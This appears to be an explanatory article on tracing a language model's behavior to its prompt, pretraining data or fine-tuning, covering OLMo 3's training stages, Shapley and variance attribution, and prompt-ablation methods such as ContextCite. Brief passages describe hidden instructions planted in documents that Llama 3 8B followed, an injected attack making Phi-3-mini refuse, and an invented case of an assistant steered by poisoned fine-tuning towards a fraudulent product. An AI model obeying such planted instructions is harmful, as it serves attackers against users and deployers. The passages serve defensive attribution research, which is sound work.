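# How to tell whether a language model's behavior comes from the prompt, the pretraining data or fine-tuning

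## The stages that shape a language model's output

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with additional training that makes the continuation read as a reply. What an assistant writes depends on its prompt, its pretraining and its fine-tuning. The prompt is everything in the model's input. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Fine-tuning is the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

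The source of a behavior affects how hard it is to fix and who is to blame if the output is harmful. A company can delete a misleading line from a prompt in a minute, but removing something the model learned in pretraining can require new training, which may still fail. Methods for finding the source range from rerunning a prompt with one sentence removed to estimating the effect of single documents among billions, and each works only on the parts of the system that the investigator can access.

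### From the answer back to the prompt

Suppose a customer tells a bank's chat assistant that a blocked card has ruined her holiday, and the reply opens with "Your feelings are valid." The model did not produce that sentence in one piece. It works in tokens, units that are each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a token's probability, its log-probability, because the probability of a whole reply is a product over its tokens and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

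log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. A log-probability of 0 means the model is certain to produce the text, and lower values mean the text is less likely. Because the software draws at random, the customer's reply is one of many the model could have given to the same prompt. One reply isn't enough to tell whether the model writes the phrase nearly every time or once in five hundred.

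The model received more than the customer's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages with different roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain whatever a program returned, such as a web page or a search result. Outside OpenAI, "system prompt" usually means the standing instructions that a deployer (the company that offers the model to users) places before the conversation. In OpenAI's scheme, those instructions go in the developer message. Any of these layers could explain the bank's reply. The standing instructions may require the model to express sympathy before offering solutions, a retrieved help-desk article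 may contain the phrase, or the assistant may have used it in an earlier reply.

The roles are also ranked by authority. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages, while tool output and quoted text have no authority by default. This ranking determines which instructions the model should follow, but text without authority can still influence the output. A retrieved article, for example, can shift the probability of every token that comes after it.

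The conversation on the screen may also differ from the prompt the model received. Developers can insert assistant messages that the model never generated, and ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, which users may not notice. OpenAI also trains its models towards the principles in the *Model Spec*, including "root" rules that no message can override, so a refusal may follow a written rule that isn't in the prompt.

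### The weights

Two models reply differently to the same prompt because their weights differ. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how a network turns its input into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its own result, and the final state determines the probabilities for the next token. Some attribution methods compare these internal states instead of text.

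Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. In next-token prediction, the loss is the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

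Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. They leave a weight matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 524,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. An adapter also makes attribution easier, because it contains everything that this round of fine-tuning changed and an investigator can remove it.

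### One model, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is one of the few developers that publish what their models were trained on. Its first open model, *OLMo* (2024), came with the full pretraining corpus, tools for reconstructing the order of the training data, and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints. For its successor OLMo 3, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, Ai2 released the same kinds of material for every later training stage as well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the composition of each dataset. The 7-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before answering was trained in the following stages.

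| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), scientific PDFs (14%), code (7%), mathematics, encyclopedias | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected web pages and PDFs, code, mathematics, question-and-answer data, instructions, reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long PDFs (about a third), more of the mid-training mix (about two thirds) | 50 billion tokens |
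| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with complete reasoning and answers | 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic way of grading answers | 105,000 prompts |

The first three stages all use next-token prediction and produce the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token loss to example replies. For preference training, OLMo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a fixed copy of the model.

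Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model generates a group of replies to one prompt, a grader gives each reply a reward r, and training makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)

where G is the number of replies in the group. For mathematics, the grader compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For open-ended chat, another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, gives a score between 0 and 1. This matters for anyone hoping to trace a behavior to a document. The text that changed the weights at this stage is text that the model itself generated, and the dataset contains only the prompts and, for some tasks, something to check the answers against.

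The amounts in the table are a poor guide to each stage's influence. Mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Ettinger and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage. This is one reason why we can't say how much of a model's behavior came from pretraining without first defining "how much".

### Why the stages are hard to tell apart

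The boundaries between these stages are less firm than a six-row table suggests, and their names are unsettled. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training" to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and finds no agreed definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) has to supply a working definition. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), Tu, Zhang and colleagues count long-context extension among the aims of mid-training, whereas Ai2 treats it as a separate stage. Developers also order the stages differently. Meta extended the context of Llama 3.1 before mid-training, Alibaba did so after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and 3, and the makers of GLM 4.5 did so after supervised fine-tuning.

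Assistant-style text enters training before post-training begins. About 6% of OLMo 3's mid-training tokens come from two instruction collections, Flan and Tülu 3, and a further 8% are reasoning traces. Tülu 3 is Ai2's own earlier fine-tuning collection, and some of its prompts reappear in supervised fine-tuning with new answers, then in preference training and reinforcement learning. If OLMo 3 answers one of those prompts in a characteristic way, it may have learned to do so both before and during fine-tuning.

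Searching the corpus for the special markers that separate a user's turn from an assistant's would miss this material, because Ettinger and colleagues removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines. When they tried leaving the markers in, the base model printed them in its answers, which broke the automatic scoring and lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 49 to 0.

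In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee measured the effect of this early exposure. They gave OLMo 3 7B questions at different points in its training and scored whether each completion was a usable answer in the role of an assistant. The share that qualified was 0.6% before mid-training, 14.5% after mid-training but before any post-training, and 98% for Ai2's published supervised fine-tuned version. Most of the increase still comes from fine-tuning, which makes the model a dependable assistant, but the model can already act as one some of the time before fine-tuning starts.

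Assistant-style text influences even the pretraining corpus. Ai2 ranked its web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Ai2 then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the final mix and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. The selected web text therefore probably leans towards pages that happen to resemble a chatbot's answers.

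Other models may write some of a model's training data. Most of the answers in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning came from two other companies' models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. In preference training, the better answer came from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. OpenAI models wrote some of the reasoning traces in mid-training. Ai2 filtered out fine-tuning answers that mentioned other developers or expressed Chinese political values in their reasoning, which shows that its researchers expected OLMo 3 to pick up traits from the text. Tracing "Your feelings are valid" to one of these fine-tuning examples would not explain why the other model wrote it, and that model's training data may be secret.

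The effect of each stage also depends on the others. When the researchers trained an already fine-tuned OLMo 3 to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning, the model got worse. It improved when they paired the same kind of text with poorer answers and used it for preference training. Reinforcement learning also brought larger gains after preference training than directly after supervised fine-tuning. Because such effects come from a combination of data, method and order, assigning them to one row of the table would be arbitrary.

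A smaller problem with comparing checkpoints is that some of the models at the stage boundaries are averages, so the difference between "before" and "after" includes the effect of merging. The 32-billion-parameter model at the end of mid-training is a merger of two separate runs, and the supervised fine-tuned model is a weighted merger of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates.

### Who can see what

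How much an investigator can find out depends first on her access. A user of a commercial assistant sees her own messages and the replies, and can change the wording and try again. The deployer controls the system prompt and usually has the logs and the documents from which the assistant retrieves text. But even the deployer may not have the whole prompt. OpenAI, for example, may insert system messages that developers cannot read. It also does not show developers the model's hidden reasoning, though it sometimes provides a summary.

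Access varies most among outside auditors. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers can often only query the deployed system, although they also see behavior that a company's controlled tests may not elicit. Other auditors get log-probabilities or weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of leading companies' models rarely, if ever, receive training data. Usually only the developer has both the data and the checkpoints, which is why much of the research on attribution uses open models.

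The usual labels for these levels of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, are defined inconsistently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), grey-box access means the deployer's position, with prompts and logs but no weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for limited access to a model's internals, including log-probabilities and the ability to fine-tune. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data in white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Listing the items available, such as outputs, prompt, log-probabilities, weights, checkpoints and data, is safer than relying on the labels.

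Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its prompts and retrieved documents and replay the conversations, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can look for poisoned fine-tuning data. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause by running more queries on a model that the provider may have since updated without telling anyone.

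Downloadable weights are not always enough to show what post-training changed. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3 32B but not those of its base model, so nobody outside the company can compare the model before and after post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records that anyone can download the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model and the versions that followed supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

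The most direct test of whether some documents caused a behavior is to train the model again without them, but this can be expensive even for researchers with full access. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model once takes about 56 days on 1,024 processors and costs $2.75 million. The test is more affordable with small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, presents five open base models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-processor machine. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters and none is an assistant, so they are better suited to studying the effects of pretraining than the manner of a finished assistant.

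## Deciding what "how much came from where" means

How much of "Your feelings are valid" came from the customer's message depends on what we compare that message with. If she had typed nothing, the assistant would have had no complaint to sympathize with, so her message accounts for nearly all of the reply. But the reply might have been almost the same if she had reported the blocked card without mentioning her holiday, and compared with that version, her message accounts for very little.

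Training requires the same decision. Rosser and Lee found that a model with no fine-tuning rarely gives a usable assistant's answer, so comparing a finished assistant with such a model mostly measures whether the model answers at all. A better comparison for finding the source of the sympathy is a model fine-tuned on equally helpful but drier replies. An investigator who removes documents from the pretraining corpus must either replace them with other text or train on a smaller corpus, and the two may give different results.

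A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had one factor been different. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E in these terms:

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is the alternative, and W is everything else, which stays the same in both terms. Someone has to choose C₀, and the result depends on that choice and on W. For example, fertilizer may do little for a plant in poor soil and a lot in rich soil.

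People who ask where a behavior came from may also want different things. The customer may want to know what caused the reply she got. A researcher with a million logged conversations may want to know why the phrase appears in some and not others. The bank may only want the phrase to stop. The same measurements can lead to a different answer for each of them.

### Three factors and eight rates

Imagine that investigators test the bank's assistant with and without three factors. P is a leading prompt, in which the customer asks whether she is right to be upset, rather than a neutral report of the same problem. F is fine-tuning on warm replies rather than drier ones. D is including a set of documents from counseling websites in the pretraining data, rather than the same amount of other web text. The table shows the share of replies that contain the phrase, using invented numbers.

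| | Neither P nor F | P only | F only | P and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 2% | 10% | 6% | 30% |
| With D | 4% | 20% | 12% | 60% |

The rate is 2% with none of the three factors and 60% with all of them, a rise of 58 percentage points. Adding each factor on its own raises the rate by 8 points for P, 4 for F and 2 for D, a total of 14, or about a quarter of the rise. Removing each factor from the full set lowers the rate by 48, 40 and 30 points respectively, a total of 118, or about twice the rise.

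Neither total comes to 58 because the factors interact. An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when two or more factors are present together. P and F add 8 and 4 points separately but 28 together, so their interaction is 16 points. P and D have an interaction of 8 points, F and D have one of 4, and a further 16 points appear only when all three are present. These interactions make up 44 of the 58 points. Adding factors one at a time misses them. Removing factors one at a time counts each pair's interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. Removal can also undercount. If two passages in a prompt would each produce the phrase alone, deleting either one changes nothing.

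One way to reach exactly 58 is to add the factors in sequence. In the order in which they enter a real system, D comes first and adds 2 points, F adds 8 and P adds 48. In the reverse order, P adds 8, F adds 20 and D adds 30. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. With three factors there are six orders. P comes first in two of them, follows only F in one, follows only D in one, and comes last in two:

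(8 + 8 + 24 + 16 + 48 + 48) / 6 = 25.3

The same calculation gives 19.3 for F and 13.3 for D.

| Factor | Added alone | Removed from the full set | Added in order of training and use | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 48 | 48 | 25.3 |
| F | 4 | 40 | 8 | 19.3 |
| D | 2 | 30 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Total | 14 | 118 | 58 | 58 |

Shapley shares always sum to the whole effect. A factor that never changes anything gets zero, and two factors that behave identically get equal shares. Shapley's is the only rule that has these properties and also ensures that, when two measurements are added together, each factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares for the two measurements.

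But treating all orders equally is a choice, and it splits every interaction equally among the factors involved. P gets its own 8 points, half of 16, half of 8 and a third of 16. The eight rates don't show that half of what P and F do together belongs to P. A lawyer might assign all of it to the company, arguing that customers will always ask leading questions and the company chose the fine-tuning. The shares also don't predict the result of any change to the system. P's share is 25.3 points, but removing P lowers the rate by 8, 16, 24 or 48 points, depending on what else is present.

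Even the size of the interaction depends on the units. In this example, P multiplies the rate by 5, F by 3 and D by 2, whatever else is present. On a log scale these effects add, so there is no interaction, and the shares are 47%, 32% and 20%. In percentage points, the Shapley shares are 44%, 33% and 23%. The difference matters because many attribution methods use log-probabilities, while most people care about how often a behavior happens.

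Filling in such a table takes two pretraining runs, one with D and one without, and two versions of the fine-tuning for each. Every additional factor doubles the number of conditions. Researchers have run these factorial experiments, which test every combination of the factors, but people investigating a commercial assistant will usually have results for only a few of the cells.

### The cause of a single reply

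Suppose the customer sent the leading message, received the phrase, and wants to know whether a neutral message would have prevented it. Sending the neutral message many times produces the phrase in 12% of replies, but each of those replies comes from a new random draw, and she is asking about the draw that produced hers.

Out of 100 possible draws, the phrase appears in 60 with the leading message and in 12 with the neutral one. If the 12 are all among the 60, the neutral message would have prevented the phrase in 48 of those 60 draws, or 80%. If the 12 are all among the other 40, it would have prevented the phrase in all 60. The rates alone don't determine where the answer lies between 80% and 100%. The same reasoning gives a range of 67% to 100% for F and 50% to 100% for D. The lower ends of these ranges add up to nearly 200% because a single reply can depend on all three factors at once.

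Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, reach a definite answer by assuming that the software adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Given a reply, the researchers infer which random numbers could have led to it, then change the model and generate the text again with the same numbers. If the whole reply were a single yes-or-no token, this method would give the customer 80%, because any random numbers that produce a "yes" when its probability is 12% also produce one when its probability is 60%.

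Other mechanisms would match the model's probabilities equally well but imply different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment on outputs can distinguish between them, and they justify their choice of mechanism partly by its long use in research on human decisions.

Another problem with keeping the random numbers is that it favors the same tokens even where they now mean something else, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. In their example, a model playing a text adventure picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In the alternative scene, option 2 is to confront a lion, yet keeping the random numbers makes option 2 more likely. They propose classifying actions by meaning, here as cautious or courageous, and keeping the class instead of the token. Their method needs only samples from the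 model, so an outsider can use it, but someone has to pick the classes. By this standard, if a neutral message would have produced "It makes sense that you're upset," the customer's message changed the wording of the reply but not its sympathy.

### Variation across many replies

A researcher with many replies can ask what explains the differences among them. The usual measure of these differences is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Analysis of variance divides it among the factors that varied.

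In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt, collected 100 replies from each model to each version, and measured how original the ideas were and how many there were ("fluency"). In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had nine models answer 497 varied user prompts five times each, and estimated how much an average user would value each answer. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and then fill in a symptom questionnaire.

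| Measure | Prompt | Model | Prompt–model interaction | Repeated draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Fluency (Haase and colleagues) | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 33.7% |
| Value to the user (Fradkin and colleagues) | 44% | 7.4% | 24% | 25% |
| Symptom score (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | 92.3% persona, 0.5% wording | 0.3% | Not estimated | 6.8%, including any interaction |

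The 40.9% figure for originality covers more than the effect of training. Haase and colleagues warn that their "model" factor combines architecture, training data, fine-tuning, default settings and the provider's system prompts. It therefore mixes pretraining with fine-tuning and may include some hidden prompt text. Separating the training stages requires comparing models that differ in only one of them.

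The shares also depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. Four of the ten bottle prompts made only minor changes to the original, such as rewording or added typos, and did about as well as it did. If all ten had been like that, the prompt's share would have been much smaller. A prompt that called the model the most creative person on the planet had a large effect, but it worked far better on some models than on others. Grok 4.1 ranked first with it and as low as eleventh with other prompts. In the ADHD experiment, the persona has the largest share because the researchers chose personas far apart, with average scores from about 1 to 29 on a 36-point scale.

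### The parallel with genes and environment

Biologists met this problem when they tried to divide human traits between heredity and upbringing. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Geneticists had avoided this difficulty by measuring heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic variation. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population they measured. A gene that everyone shares contributes nothing to the variance, however much the trait depends on it.

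The invented bank example shows the same problem. If all eight combinations are equally common, P explains 44% of the variance between their rates, F 25% and D 11%, and interactions explain the rest. If only one customer in a hundred sends a leading message, P's share falls to 25% and F's rises to 42%, even though the eight rates stay the same. Every reply in the bank's logs comes from the same model, so F and D explain none of the variance there. Yet replacing the warm fine-tuning would cut the rate after a leading message from 60% to 20%.

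Lewontin also noted that removing a source of variation can increase the total. When all eight combinations are equally common, the variance between their rates is 326. Giving every model the warm fine-tuning raises it to 441, because P and D have larger effects on models with that fine-tuning.

Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which is the trait that results from each combination of genes and environment. The table of eight rates is a small norm of reaction. Variance shares carry over from one population to another only if effects add up, meaning each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, and he thought this was rare in nature. The ADHD experiment shows how averages can hide interactions between factors. For the moderate persona, describing the symptoms as numerical ratings gave a score of 15.1, compared with 21.1 for a description in prose. For the severe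 persona, ratings gave the higher score, 30.1 compared with 28.2. These opposite effects partly cancel, which helps explain why wording appears to account for only 0.5% of the variance.

Some philosophers think Lewontin went too far. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal 2005) discusses Neven Sesardic's reply that a factor that makes a difference in one population is a cause there, whether or not it has the same effect elsewhere. Oftedal accepts this but is less convinced by his further claim that similar environments should give similar shares, since it is hard to know which similarities matter. The same is true of prompts. In the bottle experiment, scattered typos changed little, while a short persona changed the ranking of the models.

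Lewontin held that we cannot say how much of one person's height is due to genes. Northcott thinks we can, provided we name the alternative we are comparing against. This argument is convincing for individual effects, and it justifies saying that the leading message raised the customer's chance of getting the phrase by 48 points compared with a neutral one. But such effects can't be treated as shares of a whole, since here they total 118.

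Researchers can measure a language model's norm of reaction directly by giving the same model ten different prompts. They can't do this with people, because nobody can raise the same child in ten different homes. Logs of ordinary use don't give researchers this control, because users choose their models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes the equivalent problem in plants. If genetically taller plants also tend to grow in richer soil, the variance in height increases, and the increase can't be attributed to genes or soil alone. Similarly, if programmers favor one assistant and people seeking comfort favor another, comparing their logs won't separate the assistants' habits from their users' requests.

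### Noise from sampling and grading

In the bank example, with all combinations equally common, about 78% of the variance in whether a single reply contains the phrase comes from the random draw. Averaging many replies reduces this noise, but estimating an interaction takes more replies than estimating a simple effect because it combines several rates. With 100 replies in each of the eight conditions, the three-way interaction of 16 points has a standard error of nearly 10 points, which falls to 3 points with 1,000 replies each.

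Fradkin and colleagues found the same difficulty in real data when they measured which models have a particular advantage on which prompts. With one reply per model, they calculated that only 48% of the variance in the measured advantage reflects a lasting difference. Averaging five replies raises this to 82%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) explains that setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the software then always picks the most probable token, which hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

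Researchers who collect one reply per prompt may mistake noise for an effect of the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes that left the correct answer the same. They found that these changes could account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly, but they treat this figure as an upper limit because they ran each version only once. Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance to prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Romanou and colleagues also used. Both results can hold because Messing analyzed the average score over many questions, where gains on some questions offset losses on others.

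Shares for separate parts of a prompt may not have a fixed total. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) tested 3,125 combinations of prompt components and notes that shares calculated for one component at a time need not sum to the variation that all of them explain.

Many researchers use a language model to grade whether a reply shows the behavior, and the choice of grader also affects the result. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three AI graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but particular pairings of wording and grader accounted for 12.4%. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several models score the same texts on a range of qualities and found that differences between the texts explained on average only 34.4% of the variance in the scores. An investigator who relies on one AI grader could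 easily attribute the grader's habits to the model under study.

### What to change

A factor that explains little of the variance can still be the best way to change a behavior. Lewontin gives the example of inherited metabolic disorders, which can be treated by changing the environment despite their high heritability. In the bottle experiment, prompts explained 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, but none of the ten prompts was designed to change that number. Asking for exactly five ideas would probably have brought most models close to five.

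The best choice also depends on which changes are available. Northcott imagines a farm where the choice of fertilizer explains far more of the variation in plant height than the choice of breed. The farmer can afford either slightly better fertilizer for some of the plants or the best breed for all of them. She should buy the best breed, because it would add 5 units to the average height and the fertilizer would add only 3.

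The leading message has the largest effect by every measure in the second table, but the bank can't stop customers from writing it. Replacing the fine-tuning would reduce the rate after such a message to 20%. Replacing the documents would reduce it only to 30% and would require a new pretraining run. To get below 5%, the bank would have to remove both the leading message and the warm fine-tuning. A line in the system prompt telling the assistant not to use the phrase might work better and take almost no effort, even though the original system prompt didn't contribute to the behavior.

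## Testing which parts of the prompt an answer depends on

The prompt is the easiest source to test, because an investigator can change it and run the model again without changing the weights. The basic method is ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of the prompt and measuring how the output changes. Anyone who can query the model can do this, although the faster versions need access to log-probabilities or weights.

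### Reproducing the behavior

The first step is to send the whole prompt many times, with the same model version and settings, and count how often the behavior appears. A customer who retypes her message into a new chat is testing a different prompt, because the new chat leaves out the earlier conversation. If the behavior appears in an average of one reply out of 500, it takes about 1,500 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

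The next steps compare the rate under the original prompt, p₁, with the rate under a changed prompt, p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many replies:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Original prompt | Changed prompt | Replies needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 12 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
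| 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |

A dozen replies will usually reveal the large effect of the bank customer's leading message, but detecting small effects takes hundreds or thousands. If a behavior never appears in n replies, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% after 100 replies. An investigator who tests 20 sentences at the 5% level should expect one of them to look influential by chance, so any positive result is worth repeating with new replies.

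### Removing and rewording

The second step is to remove the system prompt. If the phrase disappears, the search narrows to the system prompt. If the phrase appears at the same rate, the rest of the prompt and the model's training are enough to produce it.

It helps to paraphrase the prompt before deleting parts of it. If harmless rewording changes the rate by 10 points, a deletion that also changes it by 10 points is no evidence that the deleted content mattered. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) looked for the cause of this instability. They put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and compared the models' internal states. The states began almost identical and moved further apart from layer to layer. To a first approximation, the difference in the next token's log-probability can be no larger than the distance between two states times the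 size of the gradient, so the answers can differ when the distance is large. When Liu and Chu forced the states to match at one layer, the outputs differed less. They also found that the template usually affected the model's scores for the next token more than the question did. The models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to rewording.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same pairs of sentences with instructions that emphasized agreement, contradiction or uncertainty. They measured how many of the models' labels changed and whether the changes were towards the emphasized relation. In the bank's case, a rewording that makes the replies consistently warmer is more informative than one that makes them vary.

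After paraphrasing, the investigator deletes one part at a time, and then several parts together to find interactions. If the prompt is short, the investigator can try every combination. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, gave two models the problem "3+2=" in 8,192 prompts, which covered every combination of ten worked examples, half of them wrong, and eight options for an opening instruction. Wrong examples made the correct answer less likely in both models, but right ones didn't always help. Regressions on the prompt's components explained 72% of the variation in one model's performance and 77% in the other's. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so the remaining variation can't be sampling noise and must come from combinations that the regressions left out.

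### Random deletions with ContextCite

A prompt with 30 sentences has more than a billion combinations, so an investigator can only test a sample. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into parts, usually sentences, and keep the model's original response.
2. Create random masks that keep or delete each sentence with equal probability.
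3. For each mask, compute the probability p that the model would give the original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better than a probability between 0 and 1.
4. Fit the formula below, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not.

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The weights that remain are the sentences' scores. The procedure works with few masks because a response usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

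To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. They also tested whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat deleting sentences one at a time, as well as methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When attackers hid instructions in a document and Llama 3 8B followed them, ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score in 90 of 91 cases.

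The method can also reveal causes that nobody planted. Researchers inserted an attack meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an encyclopedia article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the attack.

ContextCite's scores measure effects on the probability of one exact wording, so part of the customer's message can get a high score even if deleting it changes only how the assistant expresses its sympathy. To test what makes the assistant sympathize at all, an investigator would have to generate many replies for each mask and count the sympathetic ones. Scores can also miss indirect effects. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the supplied text may get no score for the second sentence because that sentence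 follows from the first.

### Learning from attention weights

Running the model 32 times for every response is expensive if there are many responses to explain. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the cost with a method called AT2. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which assign weights to the earlier tokens and draw more information from those with higher weights. Averaging the weights over all heads gives a good guide to influence in some models and a poor one in others, because many heads attend to text that has little to do with the answer. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head:

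score of passage i = Σₕ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to passage i)

The coefficients θ come from a training set of 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run, so the time saved makes up for the training after about 2,000 responses.

On four sets of articles and questions, AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite using many masks, and consistently more accurate than averaging the attention weights. It also worked for tracing an answer to the reasoning the model had written beforehand. But AT2 requires access to the model's internals, and it has the same weaknesses as deleting parts of the prompt because it learns to predict the effects of those deletions.

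### Passages that duplicate each other

Suppose two passages in the bank's help pages give the same withdrawal limit. The probability of the correct answer is 0.95 with both passages in the prompt, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Deleting either passage alone lowers the probability by only 0.01, although deleting both lowers it by 0.85. A passage raises the probability by 0.84 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 0.425.

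ContextCite would also give the two passages equal credit. But its formula adds a separate effect for each passage, so it can't represent a case where either passage alone is enough. Without the LASSO penalty, the best fit to these numbers predicts a probability of 0.83 with one passage and 0.27 with neither.

The problem grows with the number of copies. If any one of five copies is enough, a copy matters only when the mask deletes the other four, which happens one time in 16. On average, the five copies together get less than a third of the credit for their joint effect. With 32 masks, there is also a 36% chance that no mask deletes all five, and the copies then seem to have no effect.

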